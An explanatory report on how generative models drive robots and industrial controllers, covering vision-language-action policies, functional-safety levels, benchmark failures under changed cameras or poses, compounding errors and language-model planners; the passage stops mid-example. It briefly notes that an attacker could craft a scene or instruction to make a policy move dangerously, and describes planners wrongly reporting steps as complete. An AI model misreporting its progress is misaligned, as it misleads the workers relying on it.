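# Reliability and safety of generative AI in robots and industrial automation

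## What do generative models do in robots and factories?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of examples and produces new material of the same kind, most familiarly text and pictures. In the past few years, robotics laboratories have used the same principles to build models that produce movement, and engineers have begun to use language models to plan robots' work and write the programs that run industrial plants. A wrong output from one of these newer systems can move a robot arm, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) accordingly begins its list of the risks from AI systems that have bodies with physical harm.

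The models do three quite different jobs, and an error reaches the physical world by a different route in each.

The most direct use of a generative model in a robot is as its policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs are a type of robot foundation model, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, sorts robot foundation models by output. Control models output motor commands, joint velocities or forces. Planning models output steps or sub-goals that another controller carries out, and integrated models do both.

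Planning usually falls to a language model that also accepts images, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer declares the robot's lower-level controls, such as a VLA or a navigation function, as tools the model may call. The model receives live video, picks the next step, calls a tool and then estimates from the video whether the step is finished. Estimating progress is difficult, and Hansen and Xu report that the model was 57.4% accurate at sorting video frames into five bands of task progress, which was still better than the rival models they tried.

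A planner can nevertheless help a great deal. In NVIDIA's own tests of its robot model GR00T 2, robots with a planner assembled a toy aeroplane, a tractor and a car in 98, 97 and 97 of 100 attempts, against 71 to 84 for the same movement model alone, according to the Russian report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). But the planner also slowed the robots down. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) gives an average wait of more than seven seconds between decisions when the robot was sorting rubbish.

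The remaining job is industrial control, which needs no robot. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the industrial computer that runs machines and plants. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, executes its program, and sets its valves and motors. A language model can write that program from a description in ordinary language. It can also supervise a running plant by reading the plant's data and proposing or changing set points, such as a tank's target temperature. The two uses carry different risks. An engineer can read, simulate and test a finished program before it controls any equipment, and the program stays the same afterwards. A supervising model produces new output while the plant runs, which makes it more like a robot's planner.

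### From picture to movement

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) gives the example of a humanoid told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A typical VLA would handle this in short cycles. In each cycle, the network processes the current camera images, the text of the instruction and the measured joint positions together. In π0.7, a model from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, a language model with four billion parameters does most of this processing and a smaller "action expert" with 860 million parameters generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

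The model outputs a short sequence of movements, which engineers call an action chunk. It gives target positions for every joint at, for example, fifty successive instants, covering perhaps a second. A low-level controller, which is conventional software running hundreds of times a second or more, then compares each target with the joint's measured position and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference. The controller receives neither the images nor the instruction, so it will drive the arm just as accurately towards a wrong target as towards a right one. After some or all of the chunk has run, the cameras deliver new images and the cycle repeats. In the basic form of this design, the robot reaches the green bin by following successive chunks, without storing a complete path.

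Models predict actions in chunks because large networks are slow compared with motors. Infobae reports 124 milliseconds per prediction for GR00T 2 Turbo, the smaller version that runs on a computer inside a humanoid. That allows about eight predictions a second, and a hand moving at one metre per second travels about 12 centimetres during each one. A longer chunk makes motion smoother, but a worker who steps forward just after the last image has no effect on the policy's output until the next image. Running the model on a remote server adds network delay. Physical Intelligence, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), offers customers its models on cloud servers, while Google DeepMind promotes a separate on-device VLA for uses that cannot tolerate the delay.

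Developers have two main ways of getting movements out of a network. One is to represent movements as tokens, the items in a language model's fixed vocabulary. Perlo and colleagues describe VLAs in general as treating control as next-token prediction. A simple scheme divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and assigns a token to each step. If one action can shift the gripper by up to 5 centimetres either way along an axis, a step is about 0.4 millimetres. The network predicts the tokens for the gripper's position, rotation and closure one after another, and software turns them back into numbers. As with text, the network assigns a probability to every candidate token, and each training update raises the probability of the one in the recorded demonstration. Rounding makes the movements less precise, and predicting the tokens is slow because fifty instants with seven numbers each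 require 350 of them. Some developers therefore have a network learn a more compact set of movement tokens, as X Square Robot (2026), a company in Shenzhen, did for its model Wall-OSS-0.5.

The other way, diffusion or flow matching, does without a vocabulary and starts from random noise. In flow matching, training takes a recorded chunk *A* and an array of random numbers *ε* of the same shape, and mixes them in some proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

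*A*<sub>τ</sub> = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

The network receives this mixture along with *τ*, the images and the instruction, and has to output *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recording. In operation, the system starts with pure noise and takes a few small steps in the direction the network gives, until it reaches a usable chunk. Diffusion is a similar method in which the network typically estimates the noise to remove. All the instants of the chunk come out together, as continuous values. If half the demonstrators went left around an obstacle and half went right, a network trained to output the average would steer into the obstacle. Starting from random noise avoids this because different noise leads to one side or the other. The same image can therefore produce different movements at different times, unless the developer fixes the noise. Choosing tokens at random according to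 their probabilities has the same effect. Wall-OSS-0.5 combines the two methods, using tokens to train the main network and flow matching to generate the movements that the robot executes.

A newer design replaces the network for language and images with one that predicts video. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* presents these "world action models" as a way to give a policy some prior knowledge of how scenes change physically. One such model, GR00T 2, predicts the next seconds of video together with the movements that would produce them. In *What Is a World Action Model?*, NVIDIA acknowledges that training on flat video can leave depth perception imperfect, so a robot may overshoot or undershoot its target even when the prediction appears correct.

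The leading robot models of late 2026 include NVIDIA's GR00T 2, shown in November with its weights due in December, and Gemini Robotics 2, from July, which follows a line that began with *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) presented Physical Intelligence's π0.7 in *π0.7* in April, and the company has let outside developers adapt its latest models since October. Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip tops RoboChallenge, a benchmark on real robots, according to the company announcement in Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*. Most of the performance figures come from the makers and should be read with care. GR00T 2 reached 95% success on 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each, but Infobae notes that NVIDIA had picked the 50 from tasks on which the model already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations.

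### A path that an engineer can check

Most robots at work contain no generative models. Parada describes them as pre-programmed or remotely operated for narrow, repetitive sequences. For a conventional industrial arm, a programmer enters a list of points and speeds, and the arm repeats the same path all day to within a fraction of a millimetre. Because the path is fixed, an engineer can determine before production starts whether the arm clears the press, how far it travels after a stop command, and where the fence has to stand. Engineers now do much of this work in software. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that FANUC, ABB Robotics, Yaskawa and KUKA, which together have more than two million installed robots, are adding its simulation tools to their systems for virtual commissioning, the testing of a production line's programs on a digital model of the line.

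Kube and colleagues rank robots on five levels of increasing flexibility: fixed trajectories, robots that adjust to sensor readings, learned solutions for a single problem, foundation models, and a generalist that would need no tuning at all. As flexibility increases, the machine also becomes harder to check for the person who has to approve it. On the second level, a camera may shift the point where the arm picks up a part, but the programmer can limit the shift to two centimetres, for example, and check the extremes. With a VLA, the path depends on every pixel. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each ranging from 0 to 255, so nobody can check every possible image. Simulating a VLA policy therefore checks only a sample of the paths the robot might take, whereas simulating a fixed program checks the path it will take.

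A robot arm has a maximum reach and speed whatever path the policy outputs, so a fence beyond that reach protects people. But much of the demand for learned policies comes from places without fences. Kube and colleagues tie the interest in foundation models to collaborative robots, which companies want to reassign quickly to new jobs and run close to people.

### Dropping the part, or swinging it into someone

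A robot arm that loads steel parts from a bin into a machine can fail at its task by dropping a part, or fail dangerously by swinging one into a worker.

Reliability is how often, or for how long, the system does its task without failing, for example by dropping a part. Robustness is how well that performance holds up under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in use. For example, the evening sun may fall across a parts bin, or a new supplier's parts may arrive with a film of oil. Safety concerns harm to workers. Security concerns people who deliberately cause a failure or a dangerous movement, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) can be attacked in ways that a fixed program can't. Perlo and colleagues point out that an attacker could compose a visual scene or a written instruction that leads the policy to make a dangerous movement.

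A robot can easily have one of these properties without the other. An arm that drops one part in ten is unreliable, but it is quite safe if it works behind a locked fence. A reliable arm that has not dropped a part all year is still dangerous if it runs at full speed when someone is standing in the way. The two properties sometimes conflict, since every protective stop also interrupts the task. The surroundings can also turn a reliability failure into a safety failure, since a dropped part that would otherwise only be scrap can injure someone's foot.

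### Functional safety

Industry generally makes machines safe by adding safety functions and working out how far people can depend on them, rather than by making the machines perfect at their task. A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making these functions work when needed, with a quantified chance of dangerous failure. In a robot cell, the safety function might be a light curtain across the opening. When somebody breaks the beam, a safety controller registers the signal and a switch cuts power to the motors. The arm then stops, which is its safe state, the condition a machine must reach when something goes wrong.

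Engineers measure such a function by its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would let the arm keep moving when a person walks in. A fault in the curtain that stops the arm for no reason is a safe failure, even though it interrupts production. Engineers estimate the rate for each part of the chain, allowing for duplicated channels and for self-tests that catch faults early, and then add the rates together. With invented figures of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the curtain, 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the controller and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the switch, the function's PFH is 8 × 10⁻⁸.

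Two graded scales translate such figures into levels of integrity. Performance Level (PL), from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, runs from a to e, and Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from the IEC 61508 family of standards, runs from 1 to 3 for machinery. The upper levels matter most for robots:

| Performance Level | SIL with the same band | Dangerous failures per hour | Continuous running per dangerous failure |
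|---|---|---|---|
| PL d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A PFH inside the band is necessary but not sufficient, because PFH covers random hardware faults. A programming error is present from the first day and has no failure rate listed in a component's data sheet. The standards therefore also regulate the system's structure and how engineers develop its software.

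The bands apply to the protective function rather than the task because almost no system could perform the task that reliably. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time and makes one attempt a minute fails three times an hour, while the upper limit of PL d is one failure in a million hours. The gap between these rates does not measure how dangerous the policy is, because they count different events and most of the policy's failures are dropped parts. A protective function is also small enough to analyse. "Stop when the beam breaks" has one trigger and one correct response, whereas nobody can write down every correct way to take a part out of a bin. If the curtain and the switch work regardless of what the policy commands, the engineer who signs off the cell does not need a failure rate for the policy.

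The argument depends on that separation. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. If a factory relied on this alone to protect its workers, the model would be performing a safety function and the bands would apply to it. Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model could meet them. A model that missed one approach in a thousand would do very well on a benchmark, but with ten approaches an hour it would miss one every hundred hours, a rate ten thousand times the upper limit of PL d.

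## How and why do robot policies fail when conditions change?

A robot policy that nearly always succeeds under its training conditions can fail nearly every time when a camera is moved or the arm starts from a different pose. Most of the evidence comes from variations on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does household jobs such as putting a bowl on a stove. LIBERO is the standard test for VLAs. Several models score above 95% on it, partly because the test tasks are so close to the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that each test task has the same instruction, objects and goal as a training task, and that only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score very well on LIBERO without any robustness to distribution shift.

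### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks, changing one aspect of the tests at a time. The models included OpenVLA-OFT, an open model with about seven billion parameters that outputs a whole action chunk at once, and π0, an early flow-matching model from Physical Intelligence.

| What changed | How | OpenVLA-OFT success | π0 success |
|---|---|---|---|
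| Nothing | Original LIBERO tasks | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera | Scene camera further away, swung round or tilted | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose | Arm's joints at different angles | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Instruction | Same task in other words | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | Other colours, directions, highlights or shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | Other textures on walls, floor or table | 92.4% | 78.5% |
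| Image noise | Blur, fog or distortion | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target somewhere else | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Averaged over all ten models, the success rate fell by 62 percentage points when the camera changed and by 60 when the starting pose changed. It fell by 40 points with image noise, about 30 each with changes in lighting and layout, 25 with new wording and 23 with new backgrounds. Five of the ten models are OpenVLA or versions of it, so the average is heavily weighted towards one design, but every model lost at least 44 points when the starting pose changed.

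These changes lower success more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of several pairs of changes, and success was consistently lower than it would be if the two changes acted independently. For example, two independent changes that left 80% and 70% of runs successful on their own would leave about 56% successful together. An engineer who tests a new lamp and a new camera bracket separately will therefore tend to overestimate how well the robot copes with both.

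Some of the camera changes that Fei and colleagues call modest seem large. They moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance and swung it around the scene by 15 degrees or more, which most factories would notice. Smaller changes better show what happens after somebody knocks a camera bracket. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested some smaller changes on GR00T N1.5, an earlier model in NVIDIA's series, in four long simulated kitchen tasks such as washing lettuce. They paired each changed run with an unchanged run that had the same starting situation and random numbers, for a total of 1,040 runs.

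Under unchanged conditions, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 73.8% of runs. Turning the scene camera by up to 2 degrees didn't change the overall success rate, but turning it by up to 6 degrees lowered the rate by 18.8 percentage points, and up to 10 degrees lowered it by 13.8. Moving the robot's base by typically 5 centimetres and turning it by about 5 degrees lowered success by 15 points, and doubling both lowered it by 26.3. Dimming the lights to 40% of normal had almost no effect. Blur did by far the most damage. As Wang and colleagues increased it, success fell to 55%, then 22.5%, then zero. At the strongest setting, 59 runs that had succeeded without blur failed before the robot completed the first step of the task.

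In the twin runs, turning the camera by up to 2 degrees left the overall success rate unchanged but changed the outcome in 8 of 80 cases. Four runs that had succeeded now failed, and four that had failed now succeeded. A policy can therefore keep the same success rate while failing in situations it used to handle.

Wang and colleagues' results cover one model on 4 of 16 candidate tasks, which they kept because the model was already fairly competent at them. They also tried two other models, but these succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 runs with nothing changed, so there was almost no performance for a change in conditions to reduce.

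### What happens on real robots

All of these figures come from simulated tests of models with public weights. None of the studies tested GR00T 2, Gemini Robotics 2 or π0.7, which are newer and had more training data, so the figures can't serve as failure rates for the leading products of late 2026. There is some sign of progress between generations. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in one group of LIBERO tasks, π0 succeeded in none of its runs, while its successor π0.5 succeeded in 38%.

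Real hardware adds further disturbances. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, compared four policies on the SO-101, a cheap desktop arm with play in its joints, control delays and jittery movement. They steered the arm by hand through 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, trained every policy on them, and gave each policy 20 attempts per task. π0.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts, Wall-X from X Square Robot in 51%, and SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, in 33%. ACT, an imitation-learning policy without pretraining on language and images, succeeded in 34%. The policies moved a pen from left to right in 70% to 95% of attempts, but none succeeded more than twice in 20 attempts at putting a pink block on a plate and removing the other blocks.

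Yu and Qiu trained and tested on the same arm, so most failures came from ordinary variation in object positions and from the arm itself. They also recorded how each run failed, and the shares overlap because one run could show several kinds of failure. Of π0.5's 35 failed runs, 91% involved an unstable grasp and 91% involved repeating a movement without making progress. In 46%, the policy continued as though an earlier step had worked, for example by making the motions of carrying an object it had never grasped. ACT did this in 98% of its failures. With 20 attempts per task, small differences between policies mean little, but repeated movements and carrying motions with an empty gripper appeared in all four policies.

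### Learning the scene instead of the task

A network trained on demonstrations learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements, using any input features that help predict them. Shortcut learning occurs when the network relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. If a salad dressing bottle stands in the same place in every demonstration, its position predicts the right movement as well as its label does. The training error is equally low whether the network uses the position or the label, so the developer can't use that error to tell which it relies on.

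When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in the LIBERO benchmark, models that had scored over 90% on the ordinary version fell to zero or close to it. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once objects were moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 reached that point at about 0.4. The arm tended to go to where the object had stood in training. When the researchers removed the salad dressing it was supposed to pick up, the gripper closed on empty air at the usual spot. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

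The object-layout scores in *LIBERO-Plus* are much higher, at 70% or more for several models, even though that test also moved objects. This is partly because *LIBERO-Plus* groups two changes under one heading. Adding objects to the table did little harm to several of the models, whereas moving the target sharply reduced success. The distance also matters, because "over 90% to zero" is a fair description when objects move far enough but overstates the drop when they move slightly.

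Policies can also succeed without using the written instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on the group of tasks that vary the object and fell sharply only on the long tasks. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero because the arm usually still fetched the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings of random letters and saw nearly the same movements as with a proper instruction. If each familiar scene was paired with only one task during training, the policy could identify the task from the image alone.

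A policy that ignores its instruction will appear robust to rewording, so high robustness scores can be misleading. But not all models ignore instructions to the same extent. The original OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the wording changed, and π0 lost 33 points, so the instruction must have had some effect on their movements.

Zhou and colleagues describe the behaviour as rote memorisation of action sequences, which is probably too strong if it means that the policy replays a stored movement regardless of what the cameras show. Object positions barely vary in the ordinary LIBERO tests, so a policy that did this should succeed even without usable images. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, however, success fell to nearly zero. The test isn't conclusive, because black frames are themselves far outside the training data and could disrupt a policy for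 that reason. But the result fits better with a policy that does use its images and relies on features that stop being useful when the scene changes.

### Missing and outdated images

The choice of cameras strongly affects which changes a policy can withstand. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a scene camera, which views the whole workspace, and a wrist camera. Fei and colleagues also tested a version trained without the wrist camera. When the scene camera moved, the version with both cameras succeeded in 59.7% of runs, compared with 16.8% for the version with only the scene camera. The wrist camera stays close to the object and in the same position relative to the gripper, so moving the scene camera or changing the lighting affects its view less. When the scene camera was blacked out but the wrist camera still worked, three models succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs.

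A policy that relies on its wrist camera also performs badly when that camera fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with one camera either blacked out or frozen on its last good image. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of runs and GR00T in 51.6% with the scene camera black, but in only 13.1% and 12.2% with the wrist camera black. Freezing either camera reduced success further, to below 10% for both models. Erasing just the objects from the wrist view cut success to between 0 and 2.7%, even though the scene camera still showed every object clearly.

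Suh and colleagues measured what the arm did as well as whether it finished the job. They counted a run as disturbing its surroundings if the arm pushed another object more than 2 centimetres. With the wrist camera black from the start, π0.5 did this in 5.3% of runs. With the image frozen, it did so in 42.7%, and in 36% of runs the contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second, which never happened under blackout. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3% of runs with a black wrist image and 82% with a frozen one. Most parts fail to arrive under either fault, but a frozen image is much worse for a person standing beside the arm.

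The commands explain the difference. A black image changed the movements at once, and the arm generally moved less. With a frozen image, the commands were almost identical to normal ones for the first second because the image still nearly matched the scene. Two or three seconds later, their direction was unrelated to the normal one. The policy kept correcting for an error that appeared in every image, and moving the arm could not change the image.

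A policy that compared each image with earlier ones could detect that the picture had stopped changing while the arm moved, but most policies have no earlier images to compare. A typical VLA produces its next movements from the current observation and the instruction alone (Shen, Yang and colleagues, *LoopVLA*, 2026). This lack of memory would also help to explain the repetition on the SO-101. After a missed grasp, the scene looks much as it did before, so a policy without memory is likely to output nearly the same grasp again. It also has no record of whether an earlier step succeeded, unless the result is visible in the current picture. However, memory does not protect a policy against a new viewpoint. UniVLA, another of the ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, receives its own past actions as input but scored only 4.3% when the camera moved.

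Measured joint positions, which engineers call proprioception, can partly replace a missing picture of the arm. Suh and colleagues confirmed this on a real WidowX arm putting a block in a bowl, with ten attempts per condition. π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts with working cameras, nine with the scene camera black and five with it frozen. A version trained without joint positions failed every attempt under both scene-camera faults. Joint positions don't show where the block is, though, and both versions failed every attempt when the wrist camera was black or frozen. Two of the nine successes with a black scene camera included contact with something other than the block, which a success rate does not show.

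### How one error leads to others

When changed conditions cause a policy to make its first mistake, a separate problem often lets that mistake ruin the whole run. Standard statistical learning assumes that the examples a network meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A robot policy violates this assumption because its movements determine what the cameras see next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that as a result, total error in the worst case grows with the square of the task's length.

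Suppose that a task has *T* steps and that at each one the policy has a probability *e* of choosing a different action from the demonstrator's, as measured in situations that the demonstrator reached. If an error had no effect on later steps, the average run would contain *eT* errors. Now suppose instead that the first error takes the robot somewhere no demonstration covers and that every later step is wrong too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the arithmetic for this case. The first error falls on step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>, since all the steps before it have to be right, and it spoils the *T* − *t* + 1 steps that remain. Adding up over every possible *t* gives

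expected wrong steps = Σ *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>(*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *eT*(*T* + 1)/2

The right-hand side grows with *T*². The general bound, which also covers other kinds of error, is *eT*², although a run can't contain more than *T* wrong steps.

A policy that is wrong once in a thousand steps (*e* = 0.001) has about an 82% chance (0.999<sup>200</sup>) of completing a 200-step task without an error. At 20 commands a second, that task is ten seconds of movement. Without compounding, the average run has 0.2 wrong steps. With compounding, the upper bound on that average is 40. If every step after the first error is also wrong, the exact average is about 19, because about 18% of runs contain an error and those runs get a little over half their steps wrong on average. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average number of wrong steps without compounding, but quadruples the bound with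 compounding.

Distribution shift can greatly increase the chance of an error during a task. If a new camera position raises the error rate per step from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the chance of at least one error in 200 steps rises from 18% to 87%. Longer tasks also increase this chance. The longest task in *RoboCasa-Shift* allows 2,400 steps, and a policy with an error rate of one in a thousand has a 91% chance of making at least one error in that many steps.

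Robot movement is continuous, so no two actions match exactly, and *e* has to mean a departure beyond some tolerance. The bound is also a worst case, and real policies sometimes recover. Yu and Qiu found that π0.5 recovered from a failure on 8 of the 26 occasions when it could have, and ACT on 2 of 31. Action chunks also help by giving errors fewer chances to feed back into the policy's input. A policy that outputs 50 steps at a time makes 4 decisions in a 200-step task instead of 200, though each decision is harder to get right.

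Whether an error must compound depends a good deal on the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy has error rate *e* in the situations it reaches itself, rather than those the demonstrator reached, its extra cost is at most *uTe*. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the gripper nudges a cup 2 centimetres to one side, a skilled operator needs only a few more steps, so *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to *T*. If the gripper cracks the cup, nobody can finish the task, so *u* is as large as *T* and the quadratic growth returns. Because some mistakes cannot be undone, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* can prove that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in general, even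 one that may consult the demonstrator during training. Any better guarantee has to assume that mistakes are recoverable.

### Which remedies work?

Training on more varied data helps policies handle the kinds of change that the data cover. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs with different cameras, lights, backgrounds, instruction wording, image noise and extra objects, and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate across all the changes was 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Under camera changes, the rates were 92.8% and 55.6%.

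The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the camera result shows that a model can learn a range of viewpoints when it has seen similar ones, not that it can cope with any viewpoint. The result for starting poses improved only from 21.7% to 30.3%, probably because of how Fei and colleagues produced their data. They replayed recorded movements in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. Replaying works when the wallpaper changes, but a recorded movement played from a different pose would miss the object, and the training data included no new starting poses. Training on the other six kinds of change thus helped only a little with starting poses.

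Training on faults shows a similar pattern, but with side effects. Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera in 20% of π0.5's training samples. With the scene camera blacked out, the success rate rose from 22% to 94.7%. Some of the benefit carried over to frozen images, which were not in the training data. With the scene camera frozen, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 53%, and the share of runs that disturbed other objects fell from 25.3% to 6%. In a version of the model without joint positions as input, however, training on wrist-camera blackouts increased contact with other things when the wrist camera froze, from 5.9% to 10% of steps, though it reduced excessive joint speeds.

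Suh and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training, replacing the internal representation of the faulty camera's image with an average taken from normal images. With the scene camera black, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs that disturbed other objects doubled, from 6.7% to 13.3%. A possible reason is that a black image makes the arm hesitate, whereas the average is close enough to normal that the arm keeps moving. A developer who measured only success would miss the increase in disturbances. If people work within reach of the arm, it may be better for the policy to fail without disturbing anything, or for a runtime monitor to detect the fault and stop the robot.

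Compounding calls for a different sort of data. A skilled demonstrator rarely gets into difficulty, so ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of getting out of it. Developers can have operators begin from bad positions on purpose and record the recovery, or they can collect corrections to the policy's own mistakes. Ross and colleagues turned the second idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

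1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations that it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the data cover the situations the policy itself brings about. Ross and colleagues prove that the cost then grows in proportion to *T* when mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments, the method did better than earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Mistakes in a video game do no physical damage, but on a real robot step 2 means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes near real equipment. The algorithm lets the expert take control part of the time in early rounds, which leads to fewer useless situations and, on a robot, would also limit the damage.

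None of these studies isolates how much recovery data and human corrections help a modern VLA. Physical Intelligence pretrained π0 on a data mixture intended to include recovery behaviour, according to Fei and colleagues, but π0 still succeeded in only 6.6% of runs from a new starting pose. Fine-tuning on LIBERO's uniform demonstrations may have overwritten what it had learned. π0.5 recovered better than ACT on the SO-101, which is some evidence for broad pretraining, but the two models also differ in size and design.

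Reinforcement learning, in which a policy practises and receives a reward for success, should in principle help too, because the policy learns from situations its own actions lead to. The one direct comparison here showed no benefit. RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT with extra practice of this kind, succeeded in 68.4% of runs on the final *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark, against 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT alone. With a changed starting pose, the scores were 31.2% and 31.9%. However, practice under one set of conditions does not reward a policy for handling others, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning over deliberately varied conditions, which might do considerably better.

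Unlike a household, a factory can also keep conditions from changing. It can bolt the cameras down, shade the windows and send the arm to the same starting pose before every cycle, as most conventional robot cells already do. These measures sacrifice some of the flexibility that makes learned policies attractive. Only trials on real production lines, such as the one Siemens ran on packaging, can show how much variation remains.

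## What goes wrong when a language model plans the robot's task?

A robot can carry out every movement accurately and still do the wrong thing if its planner chose the wrong step. The VLA or other software that executes the step receives an instruction such as "place the gear on the shaft" without the reasoning behind it, so it usually cannot detect the mistake.

### From a request to a series of steps

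Suppose a worker asks a mobile robot to fetch a gear from station A and fit it onto a shaft at station C. The planner first needs a description of the scene. If the vision software merges two gears side by side into one large object, the plan will include picking up something that doesn't exist. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning for manufacturing, describes a more dangerous version of this error, in which the software mistakes an unfamiliar object for a known part of similar shape and the robot tries to force it into place.

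The planner must then choose steps that the robot can perform. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of ASIMOV-2.0, a set of physical safety tests from Google DeepMind. Each of 164 items combined a computer-generated image with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to objects that the robot could handle. Models from September 2025 broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models most often made mistakes about the shape and type of gripper, for example by choosing an object that would twist out of a simple clamp.

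A plan can also omit a precondition. If an old gear is still on the shaft, the robot has to remove it before fitting the new one. If the plan leaves out this step, the robot will push the new gear into the old one.

Other errors arise after the plan has started. If the gear slips out of the gripper on the way to station C, the planner may continue as if the robot were still holding it. It may also treat an image of the empty gripper as evidence that the gear is already on the shaft. Tang and colleagues found that planners without a memory consistently made this second mistake on a real arm, because one such image does not show whether the robot placed the part, dropped it or never picked it up. The planner then reports the step as complete and moves on.

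### Keeping the record outside the model

VLM-DEWM addresses stale beliefs and false reports of completion by storing the state of the workshop in a database, so the language model doesn't have to track it. The database holds each object's position and shape, relations such as "the gear is on the table", and the robot's current phase, such as approaching or holding. For every step, the planner must output the action, the conditions it assumes, the result it expects and its confidence. Software checks the assumptions against the database and blocks the step if they conflict. After the movement, the software compares the actual result with the expected one. If, for example, the robot should be holding a gear but isn't, the planner receives a report of the difference and uses it to plan a recovery.

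In 50 simulated assembly trials, VLM-DEWM, which uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 94% of the time. SAGE, a planner that keeps its memory as a written log, succeeded 72% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone succeeded 28% of the time. Some of the improvement over Gemini alone may come from replanning, because VLM-DEWM made 75 queries while Gemini alone had to write the whole plan in one. In a simulated town, VLM-DEWM's record of out-of-view objects was 93% accurate, compared with 56% for SAGE. Both simulations supplied perfect object positions, which factory cameras cannot provide.

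Tang and colleagues ran only 60 trials on real hardware, all with one Franka arm. In 20 of them, they caused a failure by making the part slip, adding an obstacle or moving the target. They report 95% success for their system and zero for every rival, and they also describe the 95% as a recovery rate. The recovery rate appears to be lower, because the system correctly diagnosed only 17 of the 20 failures, 6 of them at the first attempt. If it recovered from those 17 and completed all 40 undisturbed trials, it succeeded in 57 of 60, which is 95% overall but only an 85% recovery rate. The rivals' score of zero is also hard to interpret, since two thirds of the trials included no deliberate failure.

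A separate comparison gives better evidence that the record itself helps. Over 20 trials on the same arm, removing the record of the robot's phase lowered success from 95% to 55%, because the system could no longer identify where a step had failed and just repeated the step. However, the database also stores any mistakes the vision software makes, and the method requires the types of part to be known in advance.

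### A correct plan that is still dangerous

Now suppose that a worker tells a robot to clear a bench and put everything on the nearest free shelf. One of the items is a can of solvent, and the nearest free shelf is beside a curing oven. The planner produces these steps:

1. Go to the bench and grasp the can.
2. Lift it and carry it upright to the shelf.
3. Set it down in the free space and release it.
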